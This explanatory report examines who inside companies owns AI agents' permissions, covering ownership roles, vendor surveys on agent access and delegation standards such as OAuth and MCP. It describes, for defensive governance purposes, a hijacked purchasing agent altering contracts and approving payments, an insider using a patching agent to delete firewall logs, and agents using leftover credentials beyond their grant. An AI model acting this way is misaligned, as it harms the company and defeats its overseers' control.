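# Who Inside an Enterprise Owns the Permissions Granted to AI Agents

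## What an AI agent's permissions are and what owning them means

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model, usually a large language model, to choose and carry out actions through tools and accounts. Companies use agents to answer customers, write and deploy code, sort email and place orders with suppliers. An agent needs permissions to do this work, such as the right to read a mailbox or to approve an invoice in the finance system. Someone has to decide which permissions the agent gets, set them up, check them later and remove them when the agent no longer needs them. In a large company, those jobs usually fall to several teams, which divided them up when only employees and ordinary programs needed access.

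### How an agent differs from an ordinary program

An engineer can read the code of an ordinary payroll program and list every system it will contact. Oswal and Cadeddu (2026), in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, point out that this doesn't work for agents, because a model picks the action while the agent is running, from whatever tools the agent has. The model also fills in the details, such as the recipient of an email or the amount of a payment. Oswal and Cadeddu offer a design rationale but no measured results. Both work for Aurite AI, which builds software for controlling agents, so they have an interest in making the difference look large, but the observation doesn't depend on their product.

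South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, gives much the same account and adds that the instructions given to agents are imprecise. Clicking a button marked "Approve" leaves a clear record of what the user wanted. An agent may instead receive a scanned invoice with a spoken command, or a long email thread with a one-line request on top. It then has to work out what the person is asking for and how much authority they meant to give it.

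A company can't list in advance exactly which rights an agent will use, only those it might use, which is usually a longer list. Suppose an agent reorders printer paper. On most days it reads the stock level and submits one order. If the usual supplier runs out, it might search for another, open the contracts folder to compare terms and email a sales representative. Whoever sets its rights can either leave out the rights for those extra steps, so that the agent fails when it needs them, or include them, so that the agent holds them all year.

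Nobody has settled how to make that choice. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked the public how to limit an agent to the rights it needs when its actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed" (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*). *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses, and NIST is still taking comments. South sees a conflict between fixing a flexible agent's rights in advance and the principle of giving it only the rights it needs.

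Agents are also created and retired faster than the accounts companies are used to managing, and one may exist for only a single task. Oswal and Cadeddu argue that if a control requires a person to register the agent first, people will either skip it or work around it once it delays them. Since anyone who can call a model provider's programming interface can create an agent, a company's list of its agents may include only those whose creators reported them.

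### The vocabulary of access

An *identity* is the record a system uses to tell one user or program from another. A *credential* is the secret, key or token that a person or program uses to prove that identity. An *entitlement* is one specific right on one system, such as approving invoices in the finance system. NIST's glossary uses "privilege" for nearly the same thing, and a note in that entry describes privileges as "defined by an authority and embodied in policy or rules". The note treats deciding on a right and setting it up as separate acts.

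People often confuse credentials with entitlements, partly because some credentials combine the two. An API key, for example, is a long string of characters that a program presents to use an online service. Fisher and Galluzzo explain in NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post, that such a key does not prove who is presenting it and commonly gives access to everything the service offers. Anyone who finds the key in a configuration file or a log can use it. Replacing the key with a safer one helps protect against theft but does not narrow an entitlement that was already too broad.

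A *service account* is an account for software rather than a person. Companies have run scheduled jobs and background programs under such accounts for decades, and giving an agent one is the quick solution. With *delegated access*, the agent acts on behalf of a named person, within the limits of what that person may do and has consented to. South separates this from impersonation, where the agent logs in as the person. Under proper delegation, the system the agent connects to can identify both the agent and the person behind it, and can check which of the person's rights the agent received. Under impersonation, the system can identify only the person, so if an agent using an accountant's login pays the wrong supplier, every log will record that the accountant did it.

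Many agents mix the two arrangements. An agent might reconcile invoices overnight under its own account and in the morning answer an accountant's question using the accountant's access. This raises the question, discussed below, of which set of rights applies to each action.

*Least privilege* is the rule that an account should hold only the rights its task needs. The definition in NIST's *least privilege* entry covers both users and "processes acting on behalf of users", so it already applies to agents. Applying the rule requires someone who knows the task well enough to say which rights it needs, and for an agent that knowledge is always partial. Even a narrow grant may not be enough to limit an agent's access. NIST warns that an agent pursuing its goal can find leftover credentials and use them to gain more access than anyone gave it.

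### The teams, and two parties they often leave out

The security team sets the company's rules on risk, watches for attacks and leads the response when one succeeds. The identity and access management (IAM) team runs the systems that create accounts and control what each can access. It can see entitlements across much of the company but seldom knows why an agent has a particular one. Platform engineering builds and runs the shared infrastructure that agents run on, including the stores that hold their credentials. The AI team builds the agent by choosing the model, writing the instructions and connecting the tools. Connecting a tool can expand what an agent can do without changing the IAM team's records.

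South addresses the white paper to agent builders, enterprise and security leaders, and makers of consumer platforms, and expects IT administrators to govern agents' permissions through the company's central login system. This reasonably describes who holds the technical controls, but it does not separately identify the *business unit* that uses the agent or the *resource owner*, the person responsible for the system or data the agent needs to access.

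The department that uses an agent and the owner of the system it accesses know things the technical teams don't. A procurement department knows what its purchasing agent is for, which orders are routine, and when the project that needed the agent has ended. The owner of the finance system knows what someone could do with the right to change a supplier's bank details. Least privilege depends on both kinds of knowledge, and if a company leaves the decision to the people with administrator rights, they may have neither.

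### Six powers inside the word "owner"

Advice on agents leans heavily on the word "owner", and it can mean quite different things. Surace, a commentator whom Enterprise Security Tech quotes, wants every agent to have a human owner who signs off on what it can do and which systems it can touch. Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* instead describes a life cycle with a named owner for every decision, which could mean half a dozen people for one agent. It helps to break the word up. Owning a permission consists of six powers:

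- Justifying it: stating which task needs the entitlement, and for how long.
- Approving it: weighing the risk and saying yes or no.
- Configuring it: creating the account, issuing the credential, and setting the entitlement and its limits in the actual system.
- Reviewing it: checking later whether the need still exists and whether the access still matches what someone approved.
- Revoking it: removing the entitlement or disabling the credential, as routine tidying or in an emergency.
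- Answering for its misuse: explaining to management, auditors or an injured supplier what happened, and bearing the consequences.

Different people often hold these powers and duties. Two roles cover much of the list. A *technical owner* is the person or team who can change an agent's configuration and credentials, and so holds the powers to configure and revoke. A *sponsor* is the person or group accountable for why the agent exists and whether it should keep its access, which covers justifying and answering. Approval may belong to the resource owner or the security team, or, when people are rushed, to no one in particular.

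Splitting the powers can be useful, because someone who both justifies a right and approves it is checking their own work. But it causes problems when one power depends on another and the people holding them don't communicate. A reviewer who finds a needless entitlement but cannot remove it can only request its removal. CSF Tools' *03.01.05*, a copy of US government requirements on least privilege, lists reviewing privileges and removing them as separate items, so a company could review diligently and still leave every needless right in place. Revoking access also depends on knowing where it is, since incident response, as Infosys puts it, "cannot revoke authority it cannot locate". A manager may also have to answer for a right that an engineer selected shortly before launch.

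### A purchasing agent goes wrong

The Australian Signals Directorate published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* in May 2026 with five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It includes a short fictional scenario, written to illustrate a risk, in which most of this goes wrong at once. The agencies do not analyse who held which power, so the gaps described here are inferences from what the organisation does and fails to do.

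An organisation puts an agent in charge of procurement approvals and vendor correspondence, and lets it work autonomously. To reduce friction, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contract repositories. The power to justify each permission is missing from the start, because reducing friction is a reason for broad access in general but not for any particular entitlement. An agent that approves purchases plainly needs to read contracts, but it is much harder to say why it should be able to modify them.

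Useful approval is missing too. Somebody must have agreed to the project, but no one in the story asks the owner of the finance system whether this agent should be able to approve payments, or the owner of the contract repository whether it should have editing rights. Agreeing to launch an agent is a different decision from agreeing to each thing it can reach, and the organisation seems to have made only the first.

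Somebody must have configured the agent's access, since the agent works, but they set no limits on it, such as a cap on payments or a new check before each sensitive action. The agencies describe a related fault in a customer-support agent that keeps relying on authorisation decisions made at start-up. After an attacker takes over one of the agent's components, those decisions still allow access to account-management functions that should require new authorisation each time.

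The organisation evaluates the purchasing agent's permissions only at initial deployment, so nobody exercises the power to review them after that. Meanwhile, other agents come to rely on the purchasing agent's output and trust its actions, which increases the harm its permissions can do. An administrator who compared those permissions with the ones it had at launch would find them identical and might well approve them. Only someone who asked how the company now uses the agent would notice the potential for greater harm.

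Then an attacker compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow. The tool may have been low-risk on its own, but its connection to this agent gives the attacker the agent's excessive privileges. The attacker modifies contracts and approves payments without triggering an alert. Detection is delayed because the logs show a trusted agent taking permitted actions.

The scenario ends before anyone intervenes, and nothing in it shows who could have. By then, revoking the agent's credentials would also disrupt other agents that depend on it, and whoever did so would need the authority to stop purchasing for the day. The logs lead only to the agent's identity. The agencies' text attributes every decision to "the organisation" and does not identify the person who should answer to the board for the payments. Elsewhere in the guidance, the agencies do advise organisations to assign responsibility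 for harm that an agent causes.

An agent's permissions can cause harm without an attacker. Bradshaw (2026), in *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account*, imagines a procurement assistant that a team short of time runs under an existing service account with broad procurement rights. Two weeks later, auditors find orders beyond the agent's delegated authority, contracts awarded without competition and renewals at outdated prices. The assistant has also changed suppliers' bank details during a data "fix", and the finance system approved the change automatically. The agent has no named sponsor. Presumably someone once justified and approved the account's rights, but for a different program with a different job, and nobody did so again when the agent took over the account.

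### The confused deputy

The agencies call the attack on the purchasing agent an example of a "confused deputy", a trusted program that someone with fewer rights misuses to do what they could not do themselves. The name comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), an account of a mishap at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers used a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. A customer could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the staff gave it a licence to write to any file there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One customer named the billing file to receive the debugging output. The customer had no right to write to that file, but the operating system checked the compiler's licence and let the compiler overwrite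 the billing records.

Hardy asks who is to blame. His answer is that the code that produced the debugging output was correct when its author wrote it, but became wrong when the staff added the licence. To foresee this, someone would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. Making the compiler reject the billing file's name would not have helped for long, because the directory held other sensitive files and would gain more.

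The more general problem was that the compiler carried authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and the staff who had licensed it, and could not keep them apart. Tymshare first added a way for the compiler to declare which authority it was using for a given request. This soon proved too simple because some applications needed more than two authorities. Hardy came to favour what computer scientists call capabilities, tokens that both identify a file and carry the right to write to it. A customer who wanted debugging output would give the compiler a token for the destination, and a customer with no right to the billing file would have no token for it. (Hardy's employer by then, Key Logic, made an operating system based on this principle.) Delegated access applies a similar idea to agents. If the agent handles a person's request using only that person's rights, a request beyond those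 rights fails. An agent that also has broad rights of its own could use them to carry out such a request, as the compiler could.

The agencies give an everyday example. A company lets an agent install software patches and gives it write access across the file system to do so. An insider who isn't in the privileged IT group asks the agent to apply a security patch everywhere and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, because its own permissions allow it to delete the logs and nothing checks whether the insider is allowed to.

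An engineer could have found the flaw in Hardy's compiler in advance by the tedious work of reading the code and listing every place where it wrote a file. An agent has no such list, so the person who approves its access can rule out some misuse by keeping the grant narrow but cannot foresee the rest. That leaves more of the work to whoever reviews the access afterwards and whoever can revoke it.

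## Which teams say they own agent access

Surveys on agent access rarely separate the six powers that make up ownership. Most ask someone in IT or security which team is the "primary owner", or use a similar phrase, and let that person decide what owning means. The most useful surveys ask separately who controls agents' access and who answers for agents' mistakes.

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a non-profit association of security practitioners and companies, ran that survey online in January 2026 and received 228 responses from IT and security professionals. Aembit, which sells access management for AI agents, paid for the survey and wrote the questionnaire with CSA's analysts. Baron (2026) wrote up the results for CSA.

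### Control and blame in one survey

The first question was about who is primarily responsible for deciding how agents authenticate and access systems. The second was about who is responsible when an agent takes an unintended or undesired action.

| Answer | Primary owner of agent access | Answers for an unintended action |
|---|---|---|
| Security | 28% | 28% (security or IT) |
| IT | 19% | counted with security |
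| Development or engineering | 21% | 25% |
| IAM | 9% | – |
| Business or product owners | – | 18% |
| Several teams together | – | 9% |
| The user who started the action | – | 6% |
| No clear owner | 9% | – |
| Unsure | – | 15% |
| Remaining answers | 14% | – |

(The last column adds up to 101% because of rounding.)

Security and IT together make up 47% of the answers about who controls agent access but only 28% of the answers about who gets the blame. Business and product owners make up 18% of the answers about blame but at most 14% of those about control, because the teams named in the table and "no clear owner" account for the other 86%. Development's share is roughly the same for both. Technical teams therefore appear to set the access, while the business takes on part of the responsibility for what happens next.

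That comparison uses totals, so it doesn't show how individual respondents answered both questions. If 47% named security or IT as the owner and only 28% said security or IT answers for mistakes, at least 19% must have named one of those teams for the first question and given some other answer to the second. The true share could be anything from 19% to 47%. It's possible that none of the 19% work at companies where one team holds control and a different one takes the blame, since "several teams" and "unsure" together drew 24% of the answers, enough to account for all of them.

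At least about 10% of respondents held a business owner or a user responsible for an agent's mistakes but named a technical team, or nobody, as the owner of its access. Some 24% said that a business or product owner, or the user who started the action, answers for those mistakes, while at most 14% could have named either of them as the owner of access.

A table matching each respondent's two answers would narrow these ranges considerably. Some uncertainty would remain, because both questions are about what usually happens, and a respondent may have had a coding assistant in mind for one and a customer-service agent for the other. The first question is also vague about which power it covers. A team that determines how agents authenticate may have chosen the login method for the whole company without approving any particular entitlement. Neither question covers who justifies an agent's access,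 who reviews it or who can revoke it.

IBM (2026) avoided the matching problem by asking about control and blame together. Two-thirds of chief information officers (CIOs) and chief technology officers said their companies hold them accountable for AI systems they do not fully control. *CIOs, CTOs face growing AI control gap as enterprise deployment scales*, in Frontier Enterprise, reports that IBM's research institute and Oxford Economics surveyed 2,000 senior executives in 33 geographies between January and April 2026. But the survey covered AI systems of every kind, not just agents, and the word "fully" makes it easy to say yes, since few executives fully control any large system. A CIO who feels exposed also has a reason to say so.

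### Different questions, different owners

CSA ran three more surveys on the same terms, with a vendor paying for each and helping to write the questions. Cloud Security Alliance (2026) describes the one for Strata Identity, and Strata's own summary gives the ownership figures. A separate Cloud Security Alliance announcement (2026), about attacks that exploit non-human identities, covers the one for Oasis Security, and *Governance Maturity Is Strongest Predictor of AI Readiness and Responsible Innovation* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2025) covers the one for Google Cloud. Okta, which sells login and identity software, published its own survey in *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026). A CISO, or chief information security officer, heads a company's security team.

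| Sponsor | Respondents | Date | What the question covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | 300 IT and security professionals | Summer 2025 | Who leads the protection of AI | Security 53% |
| Oasis | 383 IT and security professionals | August–September 2025 | Most significant pain points | No clear ownership or accountability 51% |
| Strata | 285 IT and security professionals | September–October 2025 | Ownership of agent identity | Security 39%, IT 32%, AI security functions 13% |
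| Aembit | 228 IT and security professionals | January 2026 | Who determines how agents authenticate and access systems | Security 28%, development 21%, IT 19%, IAM 9% |
| Okta | 306 security executives | Finalised June 2026 | How companies govern agents' access | Deploying team manages agents ad hoc 20% |

Security is the most common answer in every survey that asks about teams, but its share ranges from 28% to 53%. Wording is part of the reason. Protecting things is a security team's job, so a question about protecting AI will tend to produce the answer "security". In the Google Cloud survey, answers to that question were concentrated on security, but Help Net Security's *Governance maturity defines enterprise AI confidence* reports that the same respondents spread responsibility for *deploying* AI across dedicated AI teams, IT departments and cross-functional groups.

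The Strata and Aembit questions look much more alike, but the results still differ by 11 points for security and 13 for IT. With random samples of this size, chance would seldom produce a gap of more than about 8 points in either share. It is also unlikely that so many companies reorganised between October and January. The answer options are a more likely explanation. Development teams, which received 21% in the Aembit survey, are not among the three groups that Strata lists as owners, and those groups leave only 16% for everyone else. If Strata's respondents had no option for developers, those whose engineers issue agents' credentials would have had to choose another group, most obviously security or IT. CSA may also have reached a different mix of people each time.

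Oasis's 51% and Aembit's 9% measure different things. Aembit's figure is the share of respondents with no clear owner, while Oasis's is the share who named unclear ownership as one of their worst problems. Oasis respondents could pick several problems, since 51% also chose excessive permissions. A company can have a primary owner on paper and still suffer from unclear ownership, for example if security runs the login service but no one has agreed who removes an agent's access when a project ends. The Oasis survey also covered non-human identities in general, including ordinary service accounts, which companies were losing track of before they had agents.

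Okta's published results describe how companies manage agents, not which team is in charge. They show that 20% of companies leave management to the team that deployed the agent, on an ad hoc basis, and 6% have no consistent approach. A third of the executives named silos between AI and security teams as a barrier. The 20% figure is useful because it describes what companies do, which may differ from who they say is in charge. At such a company, a security executive might well name security as the primary owner because it is nominally in charge, even though the deploying team makes every decision.

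Who runs AI governance, a broader question than who owns agent access, also varies with company size. *About One In Six Companies Say No Executive Owns AI Governance* (Hinton, 2026) reports results from a survey of CISOs by the research firm IANS and the executive search firm Artico. At companies with revenue under $1 billion, the CISO was the most common answer, at 26%. At companies between $1 billion and $10 billion, the CIO led with 38%, and the CISO had 11%. Above $10 billion, a chief AI officer or head of AI came first with 22%, then the CIO with 18%, while the CISO had 7%. In each group, between 15% and 19% said no single executive was accountable.

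AI governance is a wider job than agent access, and a company could easily give them to different people. But if ownership of agent access varies with company size in a similar way, a survey of mostly small firms will find more security owners than a survey of large ones, even if both are accurate. Large companies are also adding new posts. *Head of AI Security Roles Surge in Large Organizations* (Coker, 2026) puts the share of large organisations with a head of AI security at 65%, and respondents at those organisations have one more possible owner to name. The questionnaire determines whether that person is counted under "security" or under an "AI security function".

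Even security and IT are hard to separate. *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?* (Stojan, 2026) cites another IANS and Artico survey, of 662 CISOs, in which 64% reported to IT leadership. In those companies the security team is arguably part of IT, so two colleagues with the same facts could disagree about which of the two owns agent access. If an IAM team sits inside either department, they could also name that team.

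### What 228 answers can show

Suppose the Aembit survey had been a random sample of companies. Security led development by 28% to 21%. Each respondent could be counted for only one primary owner, so the 95% margin of error for the gap between the two shares is:

1.96 × √[(0.28 + 0.21 − 0.07²) ÷ 228] = 1.96 × 0.046 ≈ 0.09

The 0.07 is the gap, 228 is the number of respondents, and 1.96 is the usual multiplier for 95% confidence. The gap is therefore 7 points, give or take 9, which ranges from a 2-point lead for development to a 16-point lead for security. About 64 respondents answered security and 48 answered development. If eight had switched from security to development, the two would have tied.

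The margin of error for a lead is larger than for a single share because a lead depends on two uncertain numbers. In a single-choice question, when one team's share is too high, the other's tends to be too low, since each respondent who switches between them changes the gap by two responses. People sometimes use the single-share margin instead, which is about 6 points for the 28% and would make a 7-point lead look safe.

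Strata's figures are 39% for security and 32% for IT. The same calculation gives a margin of error of nearly 10 points for that 7-point gap, so security's lead could also be due to chance. In the IANS results for the largest companies, 73 CISOs answered, and the head of AI led the CIO by about three respondents.

Some differences are well outside the margin of error. In the Aembit survey, security leads IAM by 19 points, with a margin of about 7.5. It is fairly safe to say that respondents seldom regard the IAM team as the primary owner, even though that team usually runs the systems that hold the entitlements. The CISO's share falls from 26% at small companies to 11% at mid-sized ones, a drop about twice its margin. Okta's comparisons between countries are much weaker. Okta says Japanese companies are twice as likely as the global average to lack a consistent approach, at 12% against 6%.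 About 76 of the 306 respondents were from Japan, so the 12% is roughly nine people, compared with five at the average rate.

Margins of error assume random samples, which the CSA surveys did not use. They surveyed IT and security professionals online, and people worried about agents may have been more likely to respond, a bias that the margin of error doesn't cover. A bigger problem is that none of the CSA surveys sought out the procurement manager who uses a purchasing agent or the owner of the finance system it connects to. A security analyst may not know which agents the marketing department set up last month, and will describe the ownership of only the agents that went through security.

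In the IANS results, CISOs at large companies mostly named someone else as the owner of AI governance, which gives some reason to doubt that security staff overstate their own team's role. CISOs might prefer to name someone else if they think the owner is likely to be blamed. The direction of the bias is hard to know without asking the other teams.

Some of the Aembit survey's figures are also inconsistent. Baron reports that 18% of organisations use no agents at all, but only 15% said they do not use agents in production. The second figure should be at least as high as the first. The Cloud Security Alliance's press release, *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), uses the 15% to claim that 85% use agents in production, which cannot be right if 18% have none. If respondents without agents also answered the question about ownership, up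 to 41 of the 228 answers describe a plan or a guess.

The sponsors' commercial interests deserve some weight, though less than they sometimes get. Aembit, Strata, Oasis and Okta all sell products for managing agent identities, and each benefits if buyers believe that nobody has the problem under control. CSA's own analysts handled the data in its surveys, and there is no sign that anyone invented answers. A sponsor has more influence over which questions and answer options a survey includes, and which results the report presents first.

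### Figures that changed in the retelling

Most respondents to the Aembit survey named an owner for agent access, usually a team other than IAM, but the results are most often misread as showing that nobody owns it. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* covered the survey under a headline saying that at most companies nobody knows. Only 9% of respondents, or about 20 people, said there was no clear owner. Adding the remaining 14%, whatever they answered, would bring the total to 23%. Aembit (2026) made a different mistake by putting the words "Almost no one owns AI agent identity" beside a figure of 9%. That figure is the share naming the IAM team, which happens to equal the share reporting no clear owner.

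Baron's own heading for this finding, "No Single Team Owns AI Agent Identity and Access", is more careful, and it is true of the industry, where no one department dominates. But Baron then treats the finding as a sign that responsibility is divided inside companies, which could delay decisions after an incident. The figures can't support that inference. A hundred companies could each make exactly one team responsible for agent access, and every employee could know which team it was. If 28 chose security, 21 chose development and 19 chose IT, a survey would return the same leading numbers. Strata draws the same inference when it describes ownership as fragmented "with no clear accountability", although 84% of its respondents fell into one of three groups.

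Other answers in the Aembit survey are better evidence of confusion within companies. About 15% of respondents were unsure who is responsible for an agent's unintended action, and 63% agreed that different teams in their organisation describe agents inconsistently. A direct test would ask several people in each company, such as an engineer, a security analyst and the manager whose department uses the agent, who owns the agent's access, and count how often their answers match.

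The survey's best-known number is the 68% of organisations supposedly unable to tell what agents did from what people did. In Baron's results, 32% said they could distinguish the two "very clearly", and the 68% is everyone else, including any respondent who can tell them apart most of the time, or in most systems, and so didn't choose the top answer. Baron's summary and the Cloud Security Alliance press release both drop the word "very". Stojan has "cannot reliably tell", citing a CSA research note, but warns that the note draws on vendor-sponsored surveys with differing methods. *Over two-thirds of workers can’t identify actions taken by AI agents*, by Woollacott, applies the number to workers instead of organisations in its headline.

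The missing word matters because 69% of respondents in the same survey agreed that they could trace an agent's actions back to the underlying context or to whoever initiated them (44% agreed "somewhat" and 25% "strongly"). Since 68% and 69% add up to 137%, at least 37% of respondents must have fallen short of "very clearly" and still thought they could trace what an agent had done. Some agents do run under shared accounts or a person's own login, which is a real problem, but the survey doesn't show that two-thirds of companies can't trace what their agents do.

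Strata's summary contains a smaller change of the same kind. It says that 28% can reliably trace an agent's actions to "a human sponsor" in all environments, while the Cloud Security Alliance announcement of the same result says "a human or system". An action traced to a system may have no person who answers for it, so the share that can identify a responsible person could be lower than 28%. Strata's wording may therefore make companies look better prepared than they are.

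A survey of 250 IT and security leaders by HiddenLayer (2026), which sells AI security software, found that 73% of companies had internal conflict over who owns AI security controls. The survey covered much more than agents, including malware in public model repositories, so the conflict might be over who scans downloaded models or who pays for monitoring. In the previous edition, 76% reported an "ongoing internal debate" about which teams should control AI security. A debate is milder than a conflict, and most companies adopting a new technology should probably be having one. Neither figure specifically measures disputes over what an agent may access.

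## How agents get access and who decides

An AI agent can access a company's systems in four ways. It can act as a user, share a service account with other programs, run under the identity of the application it belongs to, or have its own identity. The method largely determines who can grant access. An employee can lend an agent their own login in a minute without asking anyone, but the IAM team usually has to create a new identity.

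### Four routes

Only the shares in this table come from the survey that Baron wrote up for CSA and Aembit. Respondents could choose several answers to a question about how organisations typically represent an agent's identity when it acts. The other columns describe the usual arrangement, judging by how each kind of account works.

| Route | Share | Who makes the grant | Who can see it | What the logs show | Who can revoke it |
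|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts as a user | 31% | The user | IAM sees the user's account, but not the agent | The user | The user, or IAM by locking the user out as well |
| Shared service account | 43% | Whoever has the account's credential, often a developer | IAM or platform engineering sees the account, but not which program is using it | The account | The account's administrator, by cutting off every program that uses it |
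| Application's workload identity | 52% | Developers or platform engineering, through the application's role | Platform engineering | The application | Platform engineering, by changing the role or stopping the application |
| Its own identity | 36% | IAM creates it, and a resource owner or security may approve each entitlement | IAM | The agent | IAM, by disabling that agent alone |

Another 12% were unsure. The answers add up to 174%, so many organisations use more than one route. The survey counts organisations rather than agents, so a company with one agent on a shared account adds as much to the 43% as a company with thousands. The data are therefore not enough to support Baron's heading for this finding, that most agents borrow an identity.

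An agent acts as a user when someone gives it their password, leaves it logged in, or installs it on a laptop where it runs with their account's rights. NIST's August blog post describes sharing credentials with agents as a common pattern, for personal and company accounts alike. Agents that operate a web browser by clicking and typing do much the same thing, and South points out that they bypass the controls companies place on programming interfaces. The IAM team's records don't change, because the account already had its rights, and nobody approves those rights again for the agent. (The 31% may include some agents with proper delegated access, since "under a human user's identity" could describe either arrangement.)

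When agents use a shared service account, whoever has the credential decides whether an agent gets access. These accounts are probably popular largely because they are convenient. In the Aembit survey, 20% of respondents estimated that building and maintaining authentication for a typical agent takes four to ten days of engineering work, and another 7% estimated more than ten. A developer can skip much of that work by copying an existing secret into the agent's configuration.

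A *workload identity* belongs to a running piece of software. The platform issues it after checking where and how the software is running, so developers don't have to store a password. SPIRE, a program that implements a standard called SPIFFE, issues short-lived identity documents that other systems can verify, and replaces them automatically. South cautions that such a document identifies the software but not the model or version choosing its actions. It also works poorly between companies that don't share infrastructure. If one application runs five agents, its logs may not distinguish them.

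Giving the agent its own identity solves that problem, and companies such as Microsoft and Okta now sell products for this. The logs then show which agent acted, but not necessarily who asked it to act. Recording that person takes the further step described below.

An agent can also have its own identity in the IAM system but get its access from elsewhere. In the survey, 25% said their organisation typically determines an agent's access by predefined rules or automation logic, 23% by the permissions of the person making the request, and 18% by the agent's own permissions. Another 11% relied on a shared account, 4% did not explicitly limit access, and 16% were unsure. Someone who writes a predefined rule may in effect be approving access for agents that do not yet exist. In the same survey, 52% said agents at least sometimes inherit access meant for a person or another system.

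The methods of cutting off access are just as mixed. Among respondents, 49% disable the agent's identity, 49% revoke its active session tokens, 42% shut down the computing environment it runs in, and only 33% change its access policies in real time. About 7% reported no clear way to revoke access. Shutting down the environment stops the agent quickly but leaves its entitlements in place, so it has the same rights as before if someone restarts it.

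### How consent becomes a token

Delegated access usually depends on OAuth, a standard that lets one program use another on a person's behalf without learning that person's password. For example, a procurement manager might want a purchasing agent to read the company's contract repository.

1. The agent's developers register it with an authorisation server, which is usually part of the company's login system. The server gives the agent an identifier.
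2. The agent sends the manager's browser to that server with a list of *scopes*. A scope is a label for a bundle of rights, such as reading contracts.
3. The manager logs in on the server's own page and accepts or refuses the scopes. If an administrator has already accepted them for the whole company, the manager may see no question at all.
4. The server sends the browser back with a short-lived code, and the agent trades the code for an *access token*. The agent also has to present a secret whose fingerprint it sent in step 2, so a thief who intercepts the code can't use it.
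5. The agent attaches the token to each request. The repository checks that the token is genuine, has not expired and covers what the agent is asking for.
6. When the token expires, the agent may use a second, longer-lived token to get a new one without asking the manager again.

The manager makes the visible decision in step 3, but other people have already narrowed the choice. An administrator decides which agents can register. The company that made the repository software decided which scopes exist, and if it offers only full access, the manager can't grant read access without edit access. The repository's owner takes part in none of the six steps unless an administrator asks them first. NIST's blog post mentions a newer specification, Rich Authorization Requests, that lets a program request more precise access than a fixed scope allows.

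Like API keys, most access tokens work for anyone who holds them. NIST recommends an extension that ties a token to a cryptographic key, so a stolen copy is useless without the key. In September, NIST (2026) also finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from attackers.

The harder problem is how often to ask for consent. South describes a marketing analyst who tells an agent to reallocate an advertising budget, which the agent turns into hundreds of separate operations within seconds. An analyst who must consent to each one will soon approve them without reading, but a single consent for them all would cover operations that nobody has yet described. South suggests that administrators set limits in advance, such as a maximum budget, and that the system ask a person only about unusual or risky requests. This would move most of the approving from the user to whoever writes the limits. A standard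 called CIBA supports this approach by sending the remaining requests to the person's phone while the agent continues with other work.

### Acting on behalf of someone

The agent often has to pass its authority on to another system. If it forwards the manager's token, the next system might have no way to detect that an agent was involved. *Token exchange* avoids this. The agent presents the manager's token to the authorisation server, along with proof of its own identity, and requests a new token for, say, the finance system. If the server's policy allows this agent to act for this manager, it issues a token that identifies the manager in the "sub" field and the agent in the "act" field. The server can also leave out rights that aren't needed for the finance system.

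The finance system can then record that the agent placed an order on the manager's authority, if someone has set it up to read and log both fields. NIST is concerned that when an agent shares a person's login, that person can plausibly deny the actions logged under their name. A token that names both the agent and the manager removes much of that doubt, although it proves only that the manager delegated the access, not that they wanted this particular order.

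Agents also delegate to other agents. The purchasing agent might ask a research agent to compare prices, and the research agent needs to read catalogues but not to place orders. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review by Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), holds that in a well-formed system authority only narrows as it passes down such a chain. Token exchange can enforce this, but it requires contacting the server at every step. South describes alternative tokens, called Macaroons and Biscuits, that an agent can restrict and pass on by itself. They save time, but the copies can't be cancelled immediately if the manager later withdraws consent. Limiting how many times each token works would at least cap the damage.

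According to South's October 2025 white paper, typical agent workflows did not yet support acting on behalf of a user in this way, and no popular protocol handled an agent shared by a team whose members have different rights. In March 2026 the OpenID Foundation (2026) told NIST, in response to a separate request about agent security, that the identity infrastructure agents rely on was "still maturing in its use and deployment". The survey figure of 23% for agents whose access depends on the requesting person doesn't show how many of those agents use tokens that also name the agent.

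### The connection behind the tool

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common way to connect agents to tools. A tool's provider runs an MCP server, which describes the tool's functions to the agent and passes the agent's requests to the tool. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 tools that developers created in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026. The protocol originally had no authentication but now uses OAuth, which Booth and colleagues describe as its primary method for authorising agents.

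That authorisation covers only the connection between the agent and the MCP server. The server needs separate access to the system behind the tool, such as a customer database, and South found that this second connection often relied on custom code. Suppose the manager has consented to reading contracts, but the MCP server logs in to the repository with an account that can also edit them. The repository never receives the read-only OAuth token, so only the MCP server's own code prevents an edit, and the server could become a confused deputy. A security team that finds the manager's consent suitably narrow could miss this, because the broader right belongs to an account that the tool's developers set up.

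Registration can be a weak point too. MCP used a feature that lets any agent register itself with a server and receive credentials. This saves work when thousands of agents need to connect to thousands of tools, but South warns that it also produces anonymous clients with no link to a developer, organisation or anyone else accountable for them. Under one proposed fix, the agent's maker would publish a description of the agent at a web address, and the server could check that description before trusting the agent.

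### Creating and removing identities

OAuth controls what an agent can do with an identity but doesn't create or delete the identity. Companies often use the System for Cross-domain Identity Management (SCIM) for that. When someone joins a company, the personnel system can trigger SCIM messages that create their accounts in email, finance and other applications. When they change jobs or leave, further messages update or remove the accounts. Booth and colleagues note that SCIM does not itself check anyone's identity or authorise their actions.

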